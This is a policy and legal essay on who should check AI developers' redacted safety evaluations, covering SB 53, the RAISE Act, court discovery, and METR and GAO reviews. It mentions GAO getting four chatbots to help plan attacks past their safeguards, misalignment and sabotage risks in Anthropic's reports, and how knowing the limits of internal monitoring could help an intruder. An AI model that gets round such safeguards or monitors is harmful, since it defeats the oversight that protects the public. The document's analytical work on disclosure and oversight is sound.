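# Who should check an AI developer's withheld safety evaluations: courts, regulators, third parties or the developer itself

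## What developers withhold, from whom and on what grounds

Companies that build large AI models keep part of their safety evaluations confidential. These evaluations are tests or written assessments of whether a model, or the way a developer uses it, could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging work inside the company that built it. Developers publish many of them with redactions, which are passages removed before a document reaches a given audience. For the most part, each developer writes its own rules for redaction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the maker of the Claude models will handle catastrophic risks, has a section on publication and redactions.

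Alternatively, a judge, a government agency or an independent organisation could read the missing passages and assess whether the developer had good reason to remove them. How much any of them could add depends on what developers withhold, from whom, and why.

### What an evaluation contains

Anthropic described its February 2026 risk report as an evaluation of how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given the models' capabilities and the measures the company has in place. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is low. An appendix covers how Anthropic monitors its internal use of the models, how the automated monitoring performed in tests,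 what protects the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the limits of these measures.

Much of that is harmless to publish, but the details that let an outsider check a claim are often the same ones a rival could copy or an attacker could exploit. A company that says only that it monitors internal use gives nothing away and proves very little. Describing which activity the monitor skips would let readers test the claim, but it would also show an intruder how to avoid detection.

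The contents list in the public version of the February report marks one whole appendix as redacted, including its title. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, read a version with five passages that are missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic removed an entire incident from the August report. It also had a Claude model review its risk assessment and published the output, which rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that an abstracted version could have been included, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the point about abstraction is a good one, because a developer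 can often remove the dangerous detail and still report the event.

### Four audiences

A redaction withholds a passage from particular readers, and who they are matters as much as what the passage says. Publication is the extreme case of disclosure, since it gives the text to competitors, criminals and hostile governments as well as customers and researchers, and it can't be undone. A developer deciding what to publish therefore has to plan for the reader who could do the most harm with it.

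In a lawsuit, the developer would be disclosing its evaluations to an opponent, such as a rival firm or a family suing over a death. The opponent's lawyers may be allowed to read confidential papers under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see them, but the developer will still fear how those lawyers could use a bad evaluation result at trial. A regulator is usually required by law to keep what it reads confidential, but it may also have the power to fine the developer for what the evaluations show.

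A third-party assessor, an organisation outside both government and the developer, gets access to a developer's material by agreement with the developer. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the text a model generates while working towards an answer), a setup guide for assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to approve METR's post, so OpenAI decided both what METR could see and what METR could publish.

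Even one assessor's access to one company can vary within weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal copy of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out sixteen days later. For that review, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, and could redact only non-public information.

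METR had already suggested tailoring disclosure to the recipient. PulseAugur's automated summary of a 2025 METR note lists government bodies, external researchers and trusted intermediaries as possible recipients.

A dispute outside AI shows why it matters from whom information is withheld. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent March 2025 to September 2026 examining what access teams from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had to agency computer systems. Three agencies left some questions unanswered, citing pending litigation or "the nature of the information". FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reports GAO's reply that it had a statutory right to the material, had routinely obtained this kind of information before, and had kept it as confidential as the head of an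 agency must. The agencies' reasons might justify keeping security details from the public, but they are much weaker against an auditor under the same duty of secrecy as the agency. GAO still did not get its answers, so a legal right to information does not guarantee that an auditor will receive it.

### Four grounds

Trade secrecy is the broadest ground that developers can invoke. To qualify as a trade secret, information must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim specific, practical details than general descriptions, which are of little use to a competitor. For example, a developer's new rule for filtering training data may be a trade secret, but the developer can disclose that it filters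 its data without revealing the rule.

Hattingh was writing about a challenge by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, to a Californian law that requires summaries of training data, but the distinction also applies to safety evaluations. In the United States, a trade secret can also count as property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on catastrophic AI risk, explicitly exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

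The trade-secret ground protects an advantage over competitors, so it is much weaker when the reader is not a competitor and owes a duty of secrecy. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest that disclosure to everyone would serve. Some risk remains even with a reader bound to secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a careless employee at METR could leak information from four rivals rather than one.

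Developers also withhold results that would be dangerous to publish, which is a different sort of reason because the harm would fall on outsiders. For example, a full report of a test in which a model corrects a failed step in growing a pathogen would contain the correction. This reason is also much weaker, though it still has some force, when the results would go only to a few vetted readers bound to secrecy, since the harm requires a malicious reader. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Because a leaked pathogen protocol could kill people, whereas a leaked training method loses its owner money, there is reason to keep the number of readers small however trustworthy they are.

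Legal privilege is a right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers, even from the other side in a lawsuit. It lets clients speak frankly when they ask for advice, and it can cover, for example, a lawyer's memo on a company's liability if a safeguard fails. A reader's promise of secrecy does little to weaken this ground for withholding, because in American law a client who voluntarily shows such a memo to an outsider can lose the privilege altogether. A developer therefore has reason to refuse even a reader it trusts. The privilege covers the advice and the request for it, but emailing a test result to a lawyer does not make the result privileged.

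The last ground is privacy, or a duty to someone else. An evaluation may quote a user's conversation, or describe an incident at a business whose contract with the developer forbids naming it. Requiring readers to keep the evaluation secret reduces the harm but may not remove the obligation, because the developer cannot waive it without the user's or customer's consent. In practice this ground is the easiest to accommodate, because a reviewer can usually judge an incident without knowing the user's or customer's name.

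Embarrassment and the fear that a bad result will invite regulation are not valid grounds for withholding an evaluation. Overclaiming means marking material as confidential when it does not meet the ground claimed for it. An outsider who sees only the redacted document cannot tell overclaiming from a proper redaction.

### Two real cases

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a rare case in which the public has a list of what was redacted. Lucas Sato of METR gave the list in an online comment. The published version left out additional details and specific language about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that he thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for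 a public document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to the checklist increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading. Readers don't have the full details, so they have to take some of that reassurance on trust. Sato's list also gives no grounds for any of the three removals. The reasoning extracts may have been removed to protect trade secrets, since a competitor might learn from them, but this is a guess.

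In the second case, GAO withheld information although it had no product to protect. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and in under 12 hours got information from each that could help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, labels the chatbots Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which result. GAO also withheld its prompts and methods, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes. GAO said disclosure could help others reproduce the experiments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. There was also "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish anything at all, Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators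 got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

The danger of disclosure plainly justifies withholding the prompts, but less clearly the chatbots' names. Matching each chatbot to its result might steer a would-be attacker towards the most useful one, but customers and legislators have an obvious interest in the same information. In GAO's favour, it agreed with Anthropic that the tests involved too few trials to compare the chatbots, so a table naming them could easily have misled people.

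A company with a faulty safeguard needs to see the prompts that got past it, even when publishing them would be reckless. GAO treated the developers as a separate audience. It discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, whose representatives said that a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals and the rest redirections towards something less harmful, according to Walsh in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

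IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI objected to GAO's account of the tests, saying it had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside research. GAO stood by its account, and the public doesn't have the prompts and transcripts needed to tell who is right.

### An invented report with six withheld passages

Real redactions are hard to reason about because outsiders cannot see what they hide, so the example here is entirely invented. Suppose a developer publishes a safety evaluation of its newest model but withholds six passages. Below are the contents of each passage and the developer's grounds for withholding it.

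| Withheld passage | What it contains | Ground the developer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological result | The model's correct answer to a laboratory problem that had stopped trained biologists | Danger if published |
| Training method | A way of generating practice tasks that cuts training costs by a third | Trade secret |
| Poor score on a safeguard test | The filter for dangerous requests missed 31 of 100 | Danger if published; trade secret |
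| Share of internal use monitored | Automated monitoring covers 40% of what staff do with the model | Danger if published; trade secret |
| Lawyer's memo | Advice on the company's liability if the filter fails | Privilege |
| Customer's name | The business where an incident described in the evaluation took place | Duty to others |

The biological result, the training method, the memo and the customer's name each fit well with the ground given for withholding them. The safeguard score and the monitored share are harder cases. A rival could not copy anything from either number, so the trade-secret claim looks weak under Hattingh's distinction between specific methods and general facts. The danger claim is stronger. An attacker choosing among several products would like to know which filter misses 31 requests in 100, and an intruder with a stolen staff account would like to know that monitoring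 covers less than half of what staff do. But a reader needs those same two figures to judge whether the developer's safeguards work, and they are also the two the developer would least like to see in a headline. The reader cannot tell from the redaction alone whether the developer withheld them out of an honest safety concern or self-interest.

Four main candidates could decide what happens to the six passages. Under self-classification, the developer alone decides which of them are confidential, and its decision stands unless someone successfully challenges it. In a lawsuit, a judge or someone the judge appoints can read the disputed passages privately and rule on each confidentiality claim. A regulator with the legal power to demand the full text can read it and decide whether the developer's reasons for withholding the passages from the public are sound. A third-party assessor can read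 the passages by agreement with the developer and tell the public whether anything important to its conclusions is missing.

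## The case for accepting the developer's own classification

California already requires large AI developers to publish safety documents but lets them decide what to remove, and New York will adopt almost the same rule on January 1, 2027. There are practical reasons to trust the developer's judgement and also a constitutional one, since American courts sometimes treat the forced disclosure of a trade secret as a taking of property.

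### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", the companies in that group that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of these risks and the results.

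A summary leaves out most of an evaluation, and the developer chooses what goes into it. SB 53 therefore regulates only part of what a developer withholds. The developer can leave a test result out of the summary without a legal ground or an explanation, as long as the omission doesn't make the published text misleading. The redaction rules apply only when the developer has put something into a required document and wants to remove it from the published version.

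Under California's SB 53, a developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason. *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (Silberman and Craig, 2025) describes the permitted redactions as narrow. The law's wording is narrow, but the developer decides which redactions are necessary.

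The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, to the extent that the reason for the redaction allows. This qualification makes sense because a full description of a secret can reveal it, but it also lets a developer write something like "we removed a test result to protect public safety" and argue that any more detail would be dangerous. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

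A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for them, and only large developers can be liable, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

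The California Legislature gave nobody an explicit right to demand the unredacted text. The Office of Emergency Services, which handles reports under the act, receives summaries, not full copies, of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The Attorney General could seek the full text in a lawsuit, or through any investigative powers other laws provide, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

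A reason to doubt the developer's classification would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred and report it to the Attorney General. An unnecessary redaction is arguably a violation, because the penalty covers failure to publish a "compliant document". The engineer who ran a test can therefore report that the company hid the result for a bad reason, and the company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop her.

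In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed amending SB 53 to require annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. The final law does not require audits.

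### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act's publication rules, the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), allow redaction on the same grounds as SB 53, in nearly the same words. They also impose the same duty to describe and justify each redaction, the same five-year retention period and the same ban on false statements. The full act, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case, and the act creates no right for private citizens to sue.

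The final act doesn't expressly give any official a right to the unredacted text either, but it leaves more room for an official to acquire one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The New York Legislature didn't specify whether those copies would be unredacted. Each large developer must also name a contact for the office's inquiries, but the act doesn't require that person to disclose redacted passages in response.

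### Why the developer might be the best judge

A developer knows things about its secrets that an outside reader would struggle to learn, such as which methods its rivals already use, which experiments failed, and how two ordinary sentences in different chapters could together reveal a weakness in its security. Julius Hattingh, though a critic of the redaction rules, gives the hypothetical example of a novel safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone (*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, 2025). A reviewer who didn't realise that competitors had missed the premise could easily mistake it for harmless background and order the developer to publish it.

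Hattingh also counts knowledge of what does not work as a possible trade secret. A failed experiment may look worthless to a reviewer but save a rival months of effort. He accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons to protect them by law. xAI's lawyers made the same point about its training datasets, describing them in court papers as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

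The developer's knowledge is a good reason to hear from it before anyone else decides, but a weaker reason to let its decision stand. The developer knows the most about the downsides of publishing, but it also bears them, while outsiders get the benefit. Even a developer acting in good faith can leave out too much, as Anthropic in effect admitted about the incident missing from its August 2026 risk report.

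Wrongly withholding a passage is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it. Suppose a developer and a reviewer disagree about whether to publish one, and there is no way to tell in advance who is right. If the developer wrongly withholds it, the five-year retention rule preserves the text, so someone can still publish it next year. If the reviewer wrongly publishes it, nobody can take the information back from a rival or a terrorist who has read it. When each side is equally likely to be right, this favours withholding the passage.

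The argument is strong for hazardous biology, where the loss from a wrong disclosure could be enormous. It is less persuasive for evidence that a safeguard doesn't work, because delay can also cause irreversible harm if customers keep relying on the safeguard. Irreversibility is also a reason against publishing a passage, not against letting a reviewer read it in private, since nothing is published if the reviewer agrees with the developer.

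Even when an evaluation is read in private, each additional reader could leak it or have it stolen. If, for illustration, each reader had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 9.6% with ten readers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% with fifty. The California Legislature evidently took this risk seriously, since it told the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and exempted those reports from the state's public records law.

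But this argument is weaker for a document that several hundred employees can already open, because three careful reviewers add little to the danger. Extra readers matter far more for material that only a handful of employees may see, such as a pathogen protocol or the details of how the company protects its model weights.

Outside review can also be slow. xAI sued over California's training-data law in December 2025, and eleven months later the appeals court had still not ruled on temporary relief. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so a dispute of that length over the first would still have been open when the second came out. By the time a reviewer ordered disclosure of a safeguard's failure rate, the developer might have replaced both the safeguard and the model.

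A constitutional lawsuit is a poor guide to how long review would take, since reading six passages takes far less time than deciding whether a law is valid. Review also need not delay a model's release, because the developer could publish a redacted version of the evaluation on release day while someone else read the full one. Slow review could still make the missing result less useful, because readers need it most while people are still using the model.

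Finally, developers are liable for how they explain their redactions. An explanation is a public statement, and if it misleads readers about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, as with any other false claim in the document. A company that describes a failed safeguard test as a trade secret about "testing methods" is therefore taking a legal risk. This liability discourages misleading explanations without anyone routinely reading confidential material, which is a large part of its appeal.

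The penalty may do little to discourage false explanations. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it, and the good-faith exception will cover many borderline cases. More importantly, the Attorney General has to find out that the explanation was false, and nobody has a right to request the text that would prove it.

### When forced disclosure is a taking

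The constitutional argument starts from the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, because competitors then have the information. Whether the government has taken property depends largely on what the owner had reason to expect.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the 1984 Supreme Court case that recognised trade secrets as property, concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By Hattingh's account, the EPA had received some of the data under assurances that it would not publish them. A later law allowed it to release such data to protect people from unreasonable risks to health or the environment. The Court held that releasing the earlier data would be a taking of Monsanto's property, because the assurances had given the company a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that they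 would stay secret. Releasing data that Monsanto submitted after the new law was not a taking, because they came with no such promise.

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended the idea in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* in 2002. A Massachusetts law would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. No official had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court found that the company had a reasonable expectation of it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh considers this a very broad reading of *Monsanto*. If other courts follow it, a long history of not requiring disclosure could bind the state almost as firmly as a promise of secrecy.

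Supporters of self-classification can argue from these cases that a state that forces developers to publish trade secrets may have to compensate them, even if the law has a public-health purpose, as both of these laws did. An exemption for trade secrets avoids the problem. Hattingh himself expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from challenge than laws without an exemption, partly because they have one and partly because catastrophic risk is such an obvious public concern. Supporters can add that a modest disclosure law may well achieve more than an ambitious one that a judge blocks.

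The other lesson is that assurances are hard to withdraw. SB 53 explicitly allows developers to redact trade secrets. If California later repealed that exemption and demanded the redacted parts of 2026 documents, developers could argue that they were in the same position as Monsanto with its earlier data. The state would have a much better case for demanding secrets created after the repeal, although *Reilly* suggests that even those might have some protection if the exemption had lasted long enough to become a tradition.

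Courts usually decide takings cases by weighing three factors from the Supreme Court's *Penn Central* decision: the economic damage to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. The result could differ between passages of the same evaluation. A training method that cuts costs by a third would lose much of its value if published. A bad score on a safeguard test gives competitors nothing to copy, so even if publishing it drove away many customers, the developer would struggle to show the kind of economic damage that trade-secret law protects against.

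These cases concern publication, though, and only indirectly support the developer's right to make the final decision on classification. In *Monsanto*, the EPA already had the data, and the dispute was about what it could do with them. A secret keeps most of its commercial value if a regulator reads it but doesn't disclose it. The takings argument is therefore a good reason to keep trade secrets out of public documents, but a much weaker reason to stop an official from checking privately whether the information really is a trade secret.

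### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 is a useful test of the constitutional argument because it has no trade-secret exemption. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including the datasets' sources and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. It covers systems released as far back as January 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025.

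xAI argued that the law takes its property outright, and alternatively that it damages the value of that property so badly that it amounts to a taking. The outright claim is the bolder of the two, and Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won it over a trade secret. The company also raised free-speech and vagueness objections. Its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit, warned that the law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

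In early March the district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused the injunction. He wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but that is not enough for an injunction. The law firm Jones Walker notes in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional.

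xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief that Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported on. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18, 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They mentioned recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. For now, California can enforce the law against xAI.

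xAI's case against AB 2013 has so far gone badly for the view that developers are entitled to secrecy whenever they claim it. xAI had to explain to a judge what it would lose, and generalities didn't persuade him. A developer redacting under SB 53 can rely on similar generalities because nobody is there to ask for specifics. But xAI bore the burden of proof as the party seeking emergency relief, and AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, so we could infer little from the result about a law that forced a developer to publish its actual methods.

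Free-speech law may be the more serious obstacle to compulsory publication. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but found that requiring them to disclose climate-related financial risks probably violates the First Amendment. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the panel distinguished the risk disclosures because they call for predictive and subjective judgements. By analogy, a state might find it easier to make a developer publish a test score than an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is. The ruling didn't concern AI and is open to further appeal, so this is only a possibility, but it gives legislators another reason to leave developers some control over what they publish.

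### Hattingh's objections and the best reply

On September 15, 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Hattingh criticized the redaction rules in draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. One of his two main objections is that companies will redact information that is only arguably a trade secret. Often only a court case settles whether information qualifies, and until then a company has an incentive to treat it as if it does. He argues that if nobody can test the company's claim, the law in effect presumes that its redactions are valid.

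The broad definition of a trade secret makes this worse. Hattingh suggests that even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could qualify. A company that wants to hide a worrying result to protect its reputation can often find a respectable commercial argument for doing so.

Hattingh's other objection, which he considers more fundamental, is that a developer can fully comply with the redaction rules and still hide what the public needs to know, because the bills protect genuine trade secrets even when those secrets are essential to understanding a catastrophic risk. He therefore considers a public-interest exception for such cases the most important change. He also wants a procedure for the state to contest redactions.

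The final laws did little to meet these objections. Hattingh noted that the New York draft let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted text. The final act has no such clause. California's draft had none when he wrote, and SB 53 doesn't have one either. Neither state adopted a public-interest exception.

The best reply to the objection that redactions go untested is that the presumption in the developer's favor can be rebutted. A taxpayer's return likewise stands unless the tax authority questions it, and this does not let taxpayers set their own taxes. SB 53 requires redactions to be necessary and the evidence to be kept for five years, and it lets employees report abuses and the Attorney General take the developer to court. Hattingh's own proposal would also defer to the developer at first, so on the testing of claims he and the defenders of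 self-classification disagree only about what should happen afterwards. A state with limited staff may reasonably prefer to wait for a complaint rather than read every redaction.

This is a fair defence of starting with the developer's decision. It is weaker as a defence of the rest of the arrangement, because a tax authority can demand receipts, while California's Attorney General has only the developer's description of what is missing. That description can be vague whenever the developer believes detail would be harmful. A false claim of secrecy will probably stand unless an employee comes forward, and the employees who know enough may be few, loyal or worried about their careers, despite any legal protection.

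The reply also doesn't rebut the case for a public-interest exception, since even a redaction that a court would uphold can hide a serious risk. Defenders of the current rules can answer that such an exception would invite takings claims. Hattingh thinks states can reduce that danger by adopting the exception early, before developers have reason to expect that the law will always protect their secrets.

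### The six passages under SB 53

Suppose the invented developer from the previous section is a large frontier developer and publishes its evaluation to comply with SB 53. Four of the passages cause little trouble. The public-safety ground covers the biological answer, and the trade-secret ground covers the training method. The developer can describe both in a line without revealing anything, and a reader has no strong reason to want more.

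SB 53's permitted grounds for redaction don't include legal privilege or a contractual duty to a customer, although the ground of complying with other laws may sometimes cover the lawyer's memo or the customer's name. But nothing in SB 53 requires a developer to publish legal advice or name a customer. The developer can avoid both redactions by leaving out the memo and writing "a business customer" instead of the name.

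The developer can, however, redact the safeguard score, which shows that its filter missed 31 of 100 dangerous requests, if it cites public safety and explains that it removed a filter test result. If the published text also claims that the filter stops nearly all such requests, the ban on false statements applies, and the developer would struggle to claim good faith because it had the score in its own files. If the text says only that the company tested the filter and is working to improve it, the statement is true and probably lawful, but readers can't tell whether the filter missed one request or 31.

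The developer can plausibly cite its cybersecurity as a reason to withhold the share of internal use it monitors, which is 40%. A published statement that the company "monitors internal use of its models" would be literally true, but many readers would assume that it monitors most of that use. The Attorney General would need the figure to argue that the statement is misleading. The developer's regular summary to the Office of Emergency Services might include the figure, because the summary concerns the risks of internal use, but the California Legislature let the developer decide whether to include it.

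## The case for review by a court

Anyone who sues a developer can demand the unredacted text of a relevant safety evaluation, and a judge can order the developer to hand it over. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone an express right to that text. American judges have long ruled on companies' confidentiality claims, in cases about products as different as cars and fertiliser, and they now apply the same rules to OpenAI and Anthropic.

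### How a disputed document moves through a lawsuit

Before a civil trial, each side can request documents from the other in a stage called discovery. A family suing over a death might ask an AI developer for every test of the safeguard that failed. The developer can object that the tests are irrelevant to the family's claims, or that finding them would cost more than they are worth to the case. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides.

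Companies rarely hand over sensitive documents without a protective order. The parties usually draft the order themselves, and each party marks its own documents as confidential. A judge doesn't review the documents before approving the order.

In a dispute between two competing fertiliser suppliers, Calamco and J.R. Simplot, for example, the protective order had two levels. A document marked "Confidential" could go to the other company's lawyers, and to executives and experts who needed it for the case. A document marked "Outside Counsels' Eyes Only" could go to the other company's outside law firm but not to its in-house lawyers or other staff. To use the stricter mark, a company needed only a good-faith belief that showing the document to its opponent might harm it competitively. Litigation therefore also starts with the parties classifying their own documents, and a mark stays in place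 unless someone challenges it.

Simplot put the stricter mark on a supply agreement and on spreadsheets of its prices, sales and profit margins. Calamco objected, and Simplot relaxed the marks on one document and on parts of an expert's report without a ruling from the judge. They couldn't settle the rest, so Simplot asked the court to keep those marks. Simplot had the burden of proof because it wanted secrecy. The judge ordered it to submit the documents for in camera review, in which the judge reads them in private.

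The judge then had to ask whether disclosure would cause a specific harm. If so, the judge had to weigh the private interests against the public ones, including whether the information was important to public health and safety. Even if that comparison favored secrecy, the judge had to consider whether the rest of the document could be disclosed with part of it redacted. Simplot won in part and lost in part, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant-Counterclaimant's Motion for Reconsideration*. Simplot submitted the documents three months after it first tried to bring the dispute to court, partly because the companies missed a deadline and left out a required filing.

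A company in a lawsuit can withhold documents it considers privileged. It lists them in a privilege log, usually with the date, author, recipients and a short description, so that the other side can assess the claim of privilege without reading the legal advice. A vague log entry can hide as much as a vague redaction notice under SB 53, but a litigant who doubts an entry can ask the judge to read the document. If thousands of entries are in doubt, the judge can appoint a special master to read the documents, as happened in the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx.

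A judge who thinks the company has claimed too much can order it to hand over the whole document or a redacted version, or to apply a less restrictive confidentiality mark. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery in a group of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. She rejected the company's confidentiality claims over most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails because the messages were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). A company can also lose a privilege by changing its position. OpenAI had said that it deleted two datasets of books because it wasn't using them, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. Legal Reader's *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* reports that Wang found the company had waived the privilege by changing its position so often. A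 district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's rulings, so neither decision was necessarily final.

### The other side and the public

A court can decide separately whether an opponent may read a document and whether the public may read it. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California answered those two questions differently for the same dataset. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, claimed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on their books without permission, and asked for a complete training dataset called English Colang. OpenAI offered only the documents longer than 20,000 words, and objected that producing everything would expose the data on a less secure system.

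On January 27, 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers the full dataset. The judge also sealed details such as its size and technical specifications, and told the parties to write a new security protocol, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The law firm compares this to an earlier order in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI, which let the newspaper's side examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. If a test result were too dangerous to publish, a judge could similarly let a few vetted experts read it in a secure room.

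A protective order covers documents the parties show each other. Many of these never reach the court's files, so no judge considers whether the public should see them. But once a party attaches a document to a court filing, the public has a presumptive right to read it. Anyone who wants to keep it secret must then ask the judge to seal it and give a reason beyond its "Confidential" mark.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set out its main test for sealing court records in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). A party that wants to seal a record must give "compelling reasons", supported by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in access. Protecting a trade secret can be a compelling reason, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself.

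*Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler*, decided by the same court in 2016, settled when that test applies. A party must show compelling reasons to seal any filing that is more than tangentially related to the merits of the case. For other filings, it need only show "good cause", which is easier. The Ninth Circuit refused to limit the stricter test to motions that could decide the whole case, because most of what happens in a lawsuit decides nothing by itself but can still involve information that the public should have. If a family attached a failed safeguard test to a motion arguing that the developer was negligent, the developer would need compelling reasons to seal it, whereas good cause would probably be enough if the same document were attached to a motion in a dispute over the date of a deposition.

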